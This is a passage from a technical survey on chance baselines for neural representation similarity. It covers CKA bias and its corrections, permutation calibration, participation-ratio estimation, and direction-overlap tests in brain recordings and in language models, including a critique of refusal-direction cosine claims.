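chance CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + n/PRx)(1 + n/PRy)].

For n = 1,000, this is 1/2 if both networks have a participation ratio of 1,000. If both have a participation ratio of 50, it is 1/21, or about 0.05.

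The inflation comes entirely from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself. When the participation ratio is large compared with n, different inputs have almost perpendicular representations in each network. Both tables are then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so their cosine, which is the CKA score, approaches 1 even if the networks are unrelated.

The typical random dot product, 1/√PR, is the chance overlap between two concept directions. But in CKA, large random dot products lower the score between unrelated networks, because they fill the off-diagonal entries with values that don't match across the networks. The table assumes the same participation ratio in both networks and, for the cosines, a shared covariance.

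| Participation ratio | Typical cosine of two directions | Chance CKA, 100 inputs | Chance CKA, 1,000 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

With a participation ratio of ten, a cosine of 0.3 is common by chance, but a CKA of 0.3 over 1,000 inputs would be about thirty times the chance level.

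Published versions of the formula use the number of units instead of the participation ratio. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent representations with identity covariance, the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix sum to an average of dX·dY/(n − 1), and conclude that the chance level of CKA is of order d/n. In that case PR = d, and for equal widths the formula above becomes d/(d + n), which is close to d/n when d is much smaller than n. For real activations, using the number of units can greatly overstate the chance level. A layer with 4,096 units and a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of 0.05 over 1,000 inputs, whereas d/(d + n) gives 0.80. Wider networks have inflated scores only to the extent that they also spread their variance over more dimensions.

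The average over a permutation null has an even simpler form, and it needs no assumption about the distribution. If one shuffles the rows of Y in every possible way, the mean CKA is exactly

√(PR̂x · PR̂y) / (n − 1),

where PR̂ is the participation ratio computed from the n inputs at hand. (It is lower than the true value when inputs are few, and the two formulas agree once this is taken into account.) The exact version also connects CKA with CCA. Whitening both representations to k components of equal variance raises PR̂ to k and turns CKA into the mean squared canonical correlation, with a chance level of k/(n − 1). Whitening therefore lowers the chance overlap of directions and raises that of whole representations.

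High dimensionality can also hide a real relationship. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network could contain a copy of another network's solution in one subspace and fill other dimensions with irrelevant activity, which pushes CKA towards 0. Suppose one network uses ten dimensions equally, and a second has the same ten plus 1,000 unrelated dimensions of the same variance. Their CKA is only 0.10 with unlimited inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the observed CKA would be about 0.14, half of it due to chance.

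### Simulations with unrelated data

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrates the inflation with pure noise. It compares a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that have the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rises steadily with the number of columns. The formula predicts a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. The score cannot go higher in this design because only one of the matrices gets wider, and a score near 1 requires both to have far more dimensions than there are inputs.

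They then compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people who looked at the same images. Shuffling the images on one side, which destroys any real correspondence, barely changed ordinary CKA. For magnetic recordings (MEG), the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the score reflects the general structure of neural data as well as responses to particular images. A more specific explanation comes from the exact formula, in which the two participation ratios determine the chance level. Shuffling rows leaves both ratios unchanged.

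Gröger and colleagues drew pairs of independent matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, using a Gaussian distribution and two with heavier tails. For these sizes, the formula predicts chance levels between 0.03 and 0.94. Ordinary CKA rose with the ratio of units to inputs (d/n), as expected, and by a similar amount when the tails were heavy.

Two other scores in these simulations help locate the cause. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the dissimilarities that two networks assign to pairs of different inputs, leaving out the diagonal. Its chance level stayed near zero at every width. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. For unrelated networks, the expected share is k/(n − 1) regardless of dimensionality, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

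Having few inputs raises chance scores more for orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one representation onto the other, than for CKA. The Procrustes score used here is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, where X and Y are the centred representations, each scaled to total length 1. A perfect fit scores 1. For isotropic data with far fewer units (d) than inputs (n), random matrix theory gives a chance level of about 0.85√(d/n). With 1,000 inputs and 50 units, the chance level is 0.19 for Procrustes and 0.05 for CKA. With 1,000 units, it is 0.75 for Procrustes and 0.5 for CKA. In very wide layers, the vectors for all inputs are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and a rotation can carry any such arrangement onto any other. Gröger and colleagues also found that Procrustes scores rise with width, but they put the effect at order d/n, which is too low for narrow layers.

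One of their controls supports a weaker conclusion than they draw. They fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks, found that the similarity vanished after correction for chance, and inferred that shared inputs alone do not produce agreement. But that depends on the inputs, because a wide random layer approximately preserves the distances between them. If the inputs vary in only ten dimensions, two unrelated random layers of 1,000 units will reproduce nearly the same distances, and their CKA over 1,000 inputs will be close to 1, far above the chance level of 0.01. No correction for dimension and sample size would remove this generic overlap.

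### Searching over layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Even if every chance score had the same mean μ, the highest of M scores would be larger than μ. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected highest score is at most μ + 3σ√(log M), where σ measures how far the scores spread above μ. This bound holds even if the scores are not independent.

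The bound explains the mechanism but barely constrains the size of the effect. If all we know about a score is that it lies between 0 and 1, σ could be as large as 1/2. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, and the bound then lies almost 4 above the mean. In practice, chance CKA varies little around its mean. If both networks have the same participation ratio, its standard deviation under shuffling is about √2/(n + PR), or 0.0007 when both n and PR are 1,000. The best of 1,024 such scores would exceed the mean of 0.5 by only about 0.002.

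Gröger and colleagues tested two synthetic networks with between 2 and 128 layers of independent noise and eight times as many units as inputs. The maximum CKA rose with the number of layers. The formula gives each pair of layers in this design a chance CKA of about 0.89, so almost all of the reported maximum comes from dimensionality and very little from the search across pairs. In real networks, layers have different participation ratios, so the search will tend to select the layers with the highest chance level, which could raise the maximum much more than random variation does.

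### Removing the diagonal

Debiased CKA removes the cause of the inflation. The procedure starts from the uncentred tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ and sets their diagonals to zero, which gives K and L. Centring in the usual way would mix the diagonal back in, so an estimator by Song and colleagues centres with correction terms instead:

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·1ᵀKL1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

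where 1 is a column of ones, so that 1ᵀK1 is the sum of all entries of K. For unrelated networks the expected value of H(K, L) is 0. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by the square root of H(K, K)·H(L, L), and unlike ordinary CKA it can be negative.

Debiased CKA showed no similarity between Murphy and colleagues' random matrices at any width. It was also zero for the shuffled brain data. When the brain data was correctly ordered, it showed slight similarity for functional MRI and none for MEG.

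The correction matters for related networks too. Gröger and colleagues construct two representations that share part of their signal and prove that ordinary CKA tends to 1 as the representations get wider, whatever the true value. When the participation ratios are equal and n is finite, the observed score is about b + (1 − b)c, where b is the chance level and c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give. For example, a true value of 0.25 with a chance level of 0.5 gives an observed score of about 0.625.

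Debiased CKA still treats the recorded units as the whole network and does not correct for a search over layers. Each H is unbiased for a fixed set of units, but their ratio is biased, so some error remains with few inputs. Debiased CKA also cannot distinguish the concept of interest from anything else, such as prompt length, that makes both networks group inputs the same way.

### Units that nobody recorded

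Brain recordings capture a small sample of neurons, and this introduces an error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then underestimates similarity. With Q recorded units from each population and participation ratios γa and γb in the full populations, its expected value is approximately the true CKA divided by

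√[(1 + (γa − 1)/Qa)(1 + (γb − 1)/Qb)].

If two perfectly aligned populations each have a participation ratio of 300, recording 200 units from each gives a debiased CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1. Recording 1,000 units from each would give 0.77.

The error comes from the denominator, which compares each population with itself. This comparison pairs every recorded unit with itself as well as with the others, and the self-pairs make up too large a share of the total when few units are recorded. The numerator compares units from two different populations, so it has no self-pairs. Chun and colleagues therefore drop the terms that pair a unit with itself, just as the earlier correction drops those that pair an input with itself. In simulations with a true CKA of 1, their estimator recovered the right value from small samples of units where debiased CKA fell far short. It is still slightly biased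 because it is a ratio of estimates, but averaging the numerator and denominator terms over N independent trials before dividing reduces this bias in proportion to 1/N.

High effective dimensionality thus inflates ordinary CKA when inputs are few and deflates debiased CKA when units are few. The second problem usually doesn't arise in artificial networks, because researchers can read every unit in a layer. Applying the unit correction anyway changes what is measured. When Gröger and colleagues tried it on data with a shared signal plus independent noise in every unit, the corrected score stayed near its maximum while debiased CKA was much lower. This is probably because the correction removes noise confined to single units as if it were sampling error, and so compares only what the units have in common, which here was the shared signal. When there was no signal, the corrected score fluctuated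 widely around zero, as expected from a ratio whose denominator is also close to zero.

### Permutation calibration

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each score. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
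3. Put the original score and the K shuffled ones in order, and take the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ.
4. Report (score − τ)/(maximum − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

With K = 200 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st of 201 values, so the original score has to be among the top ten. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original, divided by K + 1. It can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.

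Rescaling can reverse the ranking of two pairs of networks. Suppose the first pair has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and the second has a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.05. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.26, so the second pair now ranks higher. For CKA, the threshold lies just above the chance level b, so step 4 nearly inverts the relation b + (1 − b)c. This explains why calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely in the simulations.

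If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled run has to repeat the search for that maximum. Each run applies the same permutation to all layers of the second network, computes the score for every layer pair and records the highest. These maxima set the threshold. Using one permutation for all layers matters because neighbouring layers resemble each other, and their chance scores rise and fall together. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would pass a 5 per cent threshold. In the simulations with up to 128 layers, scores calibrated this way still grew with depth. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the growth.

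Gröger and colleagues report false positive rates at or below the nominal 5 per cent for all the sizes they tested, and the detection rate rose quickly as they strengthened a shared signal. When they buried the signal in noise, raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Thresholds were stable from about 50 shuffles, but Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. For linear CKA this takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card, because shuffling only reorders a table already computed.

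In trained image networks from two families, tested on 1,024 images, the chance threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88). Participation ratio probably rose with width, however, and according to the formula, the effect comes from participation ratio.

The guarantee on false positives holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that under the null any pairing of rows is as likely as any other. Inputs that include several paraphrases of one request or several frames of one video break this condition, and the shuffles then have to preserve the grouping, for instance by moving whole groups together. A calibrated score above zero shows only that the two networks respond to the inputs in related ways. Any common influence will produce such a relationship, so the procedure removes chance overlap but not generic overlap. Gröger and colleagues designed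 the procedure to re-examine claims that networks converge as they grow, where the size of the score matters as well as its significance.

### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Every version of CKA divides one estimate by others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that when units are sampled, this makes an unbiased estimator impossible. Their example has two populations. In the first, all units respond to the inputs with the same pattern. In the second, a fraction p of the units have this pattern and the others have one that is uncorrelated with it. The true CKA is then

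p / √(2p² − 2p + 1).

A researcher who samples N units from the second population learns about p only from the number that have the first pattern. The expected value of any estimator is therefore a weighted sum of binomial probabilities, which is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator of it is unbiased over any range of p. The squared Procrustes distance, which equals 2 − 2√p here, has no unbiased estimator for the same reason.

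The result does not show that the bias is large, so some estimators could still have negligible bias. The construction also relies on sampling units, so it does not settle the case of an artificial layer where every unit is known and only the inputs are sampled.

Xiong and colleagues propose to avoid division altogether. Let k and h be the centred tables of similarities that the two full populations would give over all possible inputs, with the dot products averaged over units, and write ⟨k, h⟩ for the average product of their matching entries. The squared centered kernel distance is

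CKD² = ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩.

Song and colleagues' estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the last term, and Chun and colleagues' correction gives unbiased estimates of the first two. The total is also unbiased, because a sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased.

They also show that its variance is at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/NX + 1/NY for M inputs and NX and NY units. Estimates are therefore more precise when the two representations are close. The dimensionality of the inputs does not appear in this rate. The bound tends to be lower when the numbers of inputs and units are similar. With 1,000 inputs and 50 units from each population, ε is 0.041, but with 100 inputs and 100 units from each population it is 0.03. Simulations with random networks, trained image networks and recordings from monkeys showed the predicted pattern.

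CKD must still be compared with chance. It is 0 when the two tables are identical, but for unrelated networks CKD² = ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩, which differs from pair to pair. Doubling all of one network's activations also changes CKD, and dividing by an estimated scale to prevent this would bring back the ratio and its bias. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the sensitivity to scale and do not claim that CKD is better than CKA.

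Xiong and colleagues criticise permutation calibration because setting the zero point empirically does not correct the bias from sampling inputs and units. This is a fair objection to reading a calibrated score as the true degree of similarity, especially when few units are recorded. It does not affect the false-positive rate, which permutation controls for any score as long as the inputs are exchangeable. Xiong and colleagues themselves suggest a permutation test as one option when the distance is close to zero, because resampling the data to estimate the distance's uncertainty becomes unreliable there.

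## How effective dimensionality is measured, and how the estimates err

The chance levels for random cosines and CKA both depend on the participation ratio (PR). Many papers report a different measure of effective dimensionality, and all of them estimate it from a limited number of inputs. Using the wrong measure, or a poor estimate of the right one, can change the calculated chance level severalfold.

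### Four measures of one spectrum

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions. One axis carries half the variance and the other 999 share the other half equally. If pᵢ is the share of the variance on axis i, then PR = 1/Σpᵢ², which is 1/(0.25 + 0.00025), or about 4. A common alternative is the entropy-based effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

which is about 63 here. Reaching 90 per cent of the variance takes the large axis and 800 of the small ones.

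| Measure | Value for this spectrum | Chance level that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4 | Cosines between differences of means; CKA |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 63 | None of those derived so far |
| Components for 90% of variance | 801 | SVCCA, if it keeps components up to 90% |
| Rank | 1,000 | CCA and linear regression |

PR is the right measure for random cosines because it squares the variances. An axis adds to the dot product of two random directions only if both extend along it, so it contributes λᵢ² to the mean squared dot product. The 999 small axes therefore contribute almost nothing, even though they hold half the variance.

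For this spectrum, 1/√PR is 0.50, but the typical cosine between Gaussian vectors is about 0.34, because the approximation overestimates it when one axis dominates. Replacing PR with 63 in the formula gives 0.13, and replacing it with 801 gives 0.035. Entropy-based effective rank is never smaller than PR, so substituting it lowers the estimated chance level and makes measured cosines look further above chance.

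The gap is also large for more realistic spectra. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) finds that the eigenvalues of language-model activations fall off roughly as a power law. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i in 4,096 dimensions, PR is 48, the entropy-based rank is about 430, and explaining 90 per cent of the variance takes almost 1,700 components.

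Papers use "effective rank" for several different quantities. Some apply the entropy formula to the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This gives 927 instead of 63 for the first spectrum. Others count the components above a cutoff. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) does this for the changes that alignment training makes to a model's activations. Raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20 reduced the count to 1 in Llama and Gemma.

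PR is also a poor guide to how many components to keep. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that the top components, up to the number given by PR, typically explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, but in the first spectrum the top four explain just over 50 per cent.

None of these measures depends on how tightly the points cluster. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compares embeddings of 750 machine-written metaphors on each of twelve topics. Time was the least diverse topic by the average similarity of each model's answers, since most answers compared time to a river, but it was the most diverse by PR because the small differences between those answers pointed in many directions.

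Intrinsic dimension is different because it counts the directions in which one can move locally along a curved surface. A closed curve that winds evenly through 100 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 100, and cosines between random directions depend on the participation ratio.

### Too few inputs

A small sample lowers PR for the same reason that it raises chance CKA. If every input has activations of length 1, the squared entries of the similarity table XXᵀ add up to about n + n²/PR, where the first n comes from the diagonal. The estimated PR is the squared trace, n², divided by this sum:

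estimated PR ≈ n² / (n + n²/PR) = PR·n / (PR + n).

With 100 inputs, the estimate for a true PR of 100 is 50. For the estimate to be within 10 per cent of the true PR, the number of inputs must be about nine times that PR. Chun and colleagues derive a more general formula, in which the inverse of the estimate is the sum of 1/PR, 1/n (where n is the number of inputs) and one over the number of recorded units. The last term drops out when researchers can read every unit.

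The formula assumes that the PR is large and that activations have similar lengths across inputs. If a tenth of the inputs account for nearly all the squared length, 1,000 inputs count as only 100.

A small sample also makes layers look more similar in dimensionality than they are. After centring, no estimate can exceed n − 1, and an estimate close to that limit mainly reflects the sample size. With 48 inputs, true values of 50 and 200 give estimates of about 24 and 39, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.6. Solving the formula for the true value gives a rough correction. With 300 inputs, it raises an estimate of 10 to 10.3 and an estimate of 97 to 143.

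Whether to correct the PR depends on how the directions are built. If two differences of means are computed from the same inputs, using unrelated random labels, both are weighted sums of the same rows, and their typical squared cosine is one over the *uncorrected* PR of those rows. If the directions come from separate sets of inputs, no input is multiplied by itself, so the true PR applies. With a true PR of 100 and 100 inputs per direction, the typical cosine is 0.14 for shared inputs and 0.10 for separate inputs.

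### Why the bootstrap makes the error worse

The bootstrap is a standard way to put an interval around an estimate. It draws n rows with replacement from the n rows of data, recomputes the estimate, and repeats. As *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) explains, the number of times a given row appears in a resample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each resample therefore omits about 37 per cent of the rows and repeats some of the others.

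*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* resampled 200 pairs of prompts in this way. The resampled ranks centred at or below the full-sample estimate, which the paper attributes to having only about 0.63n distinct rows. PR falls by more than it would with 0.63n distinct inputs, because each duplicate adds matches between identical rows. The number of times each input is drawn is roughly a Poisson count with mean 1, whose mean square is 2, so the diagonal terms double and the resample behaves like n/2 inputs. For a true PR of 100 and 100 inputs, the original estimate is about 50 and the bootstrap values centre on about 33. The bootstrap interval may therefore exclude the original estimate, and it is even further from the true PR.

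*CAST* (2025) puts 95 per cent intervals on effective rank and seven other layer-by-layer measures by resampling 2,000 sequences 20 times. It treats the stable pattern across resamples as proof that the differences between architectures are fundamental. That stability shows low variance, but every resample can share the same bias. Twenty resamples are also too few to locate the ends of a 95 per cent interval precisely.

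Increasing the sample size is more informative. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* compared 50, 100 and 200 inputs, and the rank levelled off at less than a quarter of the maximum that 200 inputs allow. The sample size is therefore unlikely to explain its low ranks.

### A corrected estimator

Chun and colleagues remove the bias at its source by leaving out every product that uses the same input twice. For activations with a known mean of zero, their estimator is

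PR = [average of ‖xᵢ‖²‖xⱼ‖² over i ≠ j] / [average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over i ≠ j].

When the mean has to be estimated from the same data, the estimator must include further terms that combine up to four different inputs. The numerator and denominator are then each unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, but it is usually negligible compared with the original one. For recordings that capture only some of the neurons, another version also leaves out products that use the same unit twice.

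They first tested the estimator on synthetic data with a true PR of 50. With 200 inputs and 100 units, their formula predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias when there were very few inputs or units. The noise they added had a variance of only 0.2, against a signal variance of 50, so this experiment tests the correction for sampling but is a weak test of how the estimator handles noise.

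Chun and colleagues used calcium imaging, electrode and functional MRI recordings from mice, macaques and people looking at natural images. They drew smaller and smaller subsets of images and neurons from each dataset. The estimator that corrects for the limited number of both images and neurons was the most stable, while correcting only for images left an error that depended on the number of neurons. The true dimensionality of these populations is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether the stable estimates are accurate.

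The language model test used Llama 3 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages, with activations taken at the last token. Correcting for the sampling of units made almost no difference, as expected when all 4,096 units are available, but correcting for the sampling of inputs mattered a lot. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low at every layer. It still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but it flattened finer differences that the corrected estimate showed.

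### Noise in the activations

Noise has the opposite effect, and if it adds the same variance in every direction, it pulls PR towards the ambient dimension. For example, if the signal in a layer of 4,096 units varies equally along ten axes, adding such noise with the same total variance as the signal raises PR from 10 to about 40. The estimated chance cosine then falls from 0.32 to 0.16, so unrelated directions can look related. Using too few inputs is the safer error when comparing directions, because it makes the estimated chance level too high.

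A network gives the same activations every time it processes the same text, so this kind of noise arises mainly when each row of the activation matrix is an average. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Each row held one token's activations, averaged over many contexts. Because activations varied between contexts, every average had some error, and the variance of that error differed by a factor of 700 between the eight networks.

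Oskin's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately, and compute

C = (M + Mᵀ)/2, with M = X₁ᵀX₂ / (number of tokens),

where X₁ and X₂ are the centred matrices from the two halves. Errors that are independent between the halves cancel on average, so the PR of C is free of the added variance. It differed from the ordinary estimate by less than one unit in every network, so the noise hardly mattered here despite its uneven size.

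Because both halves contain the same tokens, the products of a token with itself remain, so the split does not remove the small-sample error, although Oskin presents it as doing so. The method of Chun and colleagues can correct for both noise and small samples by combining activations from two repeated recordings and leaving out terms that repeat an input. Neither correction removes noise that persists across recordings, such as slow drift in a brain signal.

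### Choices that change the true value

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the activations it was computed from. Token position alone can change PR about tenfold, as it did between two neighbouring positions in Llama-3.1-8B. PR should therefore be computed from activations at the same position and layer as the directions.

Skipping centring can lower PR sharply. If the squared length of the mean equals the total variance, a PR of 100 drops to about 4. Chun and colleagues point out that subtracting each input's average across units generally gives a different dimensionality. For differences of means, the relevant centring is the usual one, which subtracts each unit's average across inputs.

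Dividing each unit by its standard deviation can raise PR greatly when one unit dominates the variance. The Qwen unit with 59 per cent of the variance keeps PR below 2.9 regardless of how the rest is distributed, but after scaling it has the same variance as every other unit. Scaling also changes the directions, so the cosine must be computed in the scaled coordinates too.

The choice of inputs may matter most. Mixing two kinds of prompt with very different average activations adds variance along the axis between the two averages, and if that axis accounts for half the total variance, PR cannot exceed 4. Smaller changes to the inputs have smaller effects. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asking for a metaphor "involving" time instead of "about" time raised the PR of the embeddings by about 1.

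### A reference for reading the value

A low PR can come from correlated units or from a few units with large variance. To distinguish them, researchers can shuffle each column of X independently, which preserves every unit's values but breaks the correlations between units. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, derives the average covariance after such a shuffle and the size of the deviations from it. These two results give a reference value directly:

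1/PR_shuffled = 1/PR_units + (1 − 1/PR_units) / (n − 1),

where PR_units is the participation ratio computed from the variances of the individual units. For 4,096 units of equal variance and 200 inputs, the reference is about 190, just below the ceiling of 199. A measured PR of 10 would then show strong correlations between units, while a value of 180 would show hardly any. If one unit has 59 per cent of the variance, the reference is itself below 2.9, and a similarly low measured value needs no further explanation.

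Unlike PR, this reference depends on the coordinates. Rotating the activations so that each unit lies along a principal axis makes PR_units equal to the measured PR. In the example with a PR of 10, this rotation would lower the reference from 190 to about 9.6, even though a compensating change in the weights would keep the network's output the same.

Karasan showed that the problem affects real analyses. He tested five language models, keeping only the components of a text's activations that exceeded a shuffled reference, then repeated the analysis after rotating the activations. When the analysis only centred the columns, rotation changed the number of components kept for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, even though the spectrum stayed the same. In the full procedure, rotation changed a median of 26 per cent of the decisions about whether a text contained the evidence for an answer. Shuffling again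 with a different random seed changed none. The shuffled reference is useful for finding dominant units within one network, but the gap between it and the measured PR is not a sound basis for comparing networks.

### How training changes effective dimensionality

Networks can differ in effective dimensionality even when they share an architecture and training data. Five of Oskin's eight networks trained successfully and had PRs between 98 and 107, averaged over the first five layers. The other three had clearly worse language-modelling scores and PRs between 30 and 46. Two of these three collapsed almost completely at one layer, to PRs of 2.2 and 1.1.

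Li and colleagues measured the entropy-based effective rank of last-token activations for 15,000 web texts as the OLMo-2 and Pythia models were pretrained. The rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again, while the training loss mostly kept falling. After pretraining, training on example answers or human preferences raised the rank, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. The effective rank can therefore differ severalfold between two checkpoints of the same model.

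PR may not change in the same way. In the spectrum at the start of this section, spreading the half of the variance outside the top axis over 111 axes instead of 999 cuts the entropy-based rank from 63 to 21 but leaves PR at almost 4. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to measure PR at each checkpoint, but they don't show how much the chance cosine changes.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small language models with different settings for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026). Larger batches raised effective rank, as did stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Effective rank also rose with more training data, but those runs used larger batches, which could explain the increase. Models of one size with nearly equal losses had effective ranks from 40 to 80, apparently as percentages of the maximum.

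This study provides less direct evidence about activations because it measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn final activations into scores for each word. It also used the singular-value version of the formula. The effective rank of the final activations varied much less and was only weakly correlated with that of the weights. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such measures only between models trained under matched settings.

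Raw overlap scores from different pairs of networks are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose fitted maps align the main axes within each pair. The typical chance cosine is then 0.10 for two networks with a PR of 103, like one of Oskin's successful networks, and 0.18 for two with a PR of 30. A cosine of 0.20 in the first pair is about twice the chance level, so it is stronger evidence than a cosine of 0.25 in the second, which is only 1.4 times the chance level. If one network has a PR of 103 and the other a PR of 30, the typical chance cosine is at most 0.13.

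CKA is biased in the opposite direction. With 1,000 inputs, its chance level is about 0.09 for the first pair and 0.03 for the second. If PR rises during training, the overlap between unrelated directions will fall and CKA between unrelated networks will rise, even if the way the networks represent concepts doesn't change. Interpreting a trend across checkpoints or model sizes therefore requires a separate null at every point.

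## Direction tests in brain recordings and language models

Directions from one population of neurons, or from one language model, share coordinates, so researchers can compare them without fitting a map between them. Researchers disagree about which random directions should count as chance.

### Orthogonal subspaces in motor cortex

Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. On each trial, a target appeared on a screen, and the monkey waited for a cue before reaching for it. Most neurons responded during both preparation and movement. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether activity in the two periods varied along the same directions.

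They took the ten leading principal components of each period and computed an alignment index. Let C be the covariance of activity during preparation, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ..., and let the columns of M be the ten leading components during movement. Then

alignment = tr(MᵀCM) / (λ₁ + ... + λ₁₀).

The numerator is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture, and the denominator is the most that any ten dimensions could capture. The index is 1 if both periods use the same ten dimensions and 0 if the movement components capture no preparatory variance. It was close to 0 in both monkeys.

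Random subspaces of a large space are also nearly orthogonal, so a low index could arise by chance. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues drew random sets of ten dimensions using the covariance of the whole recording. The random sets had a higher index than the real ones, so preparation and movement overlapped less than expected by chance. The real index was also lower than in four simulated models of motor cortex. The result held in a second set of recordings with more varied reaches.

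With 127 neurons, an isotropic null predicts an index of 10/127 divided by the share of variance in the top ten components, or a little over 0.08. The covariance-matched level is higher because its random draws concentrate on the dimensions that the activity uses. Suppose preparation filled ten dimensions evenly and movement filled ten others. The whole recording would fill 20 dimensions, and random ten-dimensional subspaces of it would overlap by 0.5. Matching the covariance therefore makes overlap harder to claim and orthogonality easier. The result shows that preparation and movement divide up the space the neurons use, but not that they are more orthogonal than arbitrary directions among 127 neurons would be. The two periods are still related, because a linear transformation links preparatory activity to the movement activity that follows.

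Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, applied the index to recordings of 726 neurons from people who chased prey in a simple video game. They mapped how each neuron's firing depended on the position of the player's avatar, the prey and, in some sessions, a predator. The index between the avatar's maps and those for the prey the player chose to chase was 0.15, compared with 0.12 for the other prey and 0.17 for the predator. Chericoni and colleagues report these values as both significantly above zero and significantly orthogonal.

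A value above zero is weak evidence of a relationship, because the index cannot be negative and random subspaces also give positive values. If the index for prey pools all 726 neurons, its expected value under an isotropic null is about 0.02, well below the observed values. The observed values are low only compared with a reference that has more overlap, such as a covariance-matched null or the agreement between two halves of the same data. Noisy estimates also make representations look more orthogonal than they are, and neither random null corrects for this. For the avatar and the chosen prey, the average similarity of single-neuron maps was 0.13, but the ceiling estimated from split halves of the data was only 0.22.

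### Low-dimensional activations at the refusal token

Reblitz-Richardson found low effective dimensionality in Llama and three other models at the control token that ends the prompt. At the same token, a direction separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. In the three other models, the participation ratio (PR) was 14.7 for OLMo-3-7B, 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.4 for GPT-OSS-20B. (The published headline figure for GPT-OSS, 12.8, was calculated after dividing each unit by its standard deviation.) Random directions with these covariances should have typical cosines of roughly 0.26 to 0.34.

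In Qwen, the refusal direction and a direction for the model's moral judgments had a cosine of 0.32. The layer has 3,584 units, so cosines between isotropic random directions would have a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or 0.0167. By that measure, 0.32 is about 19 standard deviations from zero. But the 95th percentile of the covariance-matched null is 0.42. If that null is roughly bell-shaped, about one in seven random pairs would exceed 0.32.

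The same comparison gave cosines of 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama, where the 95th percentiles for random pairs were 0.41 and 0.51. Reblitz-Richardson interprets these low values as active separation between refusal and judgment, but they don't support that claim. A cosine below the 95th percentile is consistent with chance, and a claim of separation needs a value in the lower tail, as in the motor cortex recordings. By the same approximation, more than a third of random pairs in OLMo and about a quarter in Llama would have even smaller cosines.

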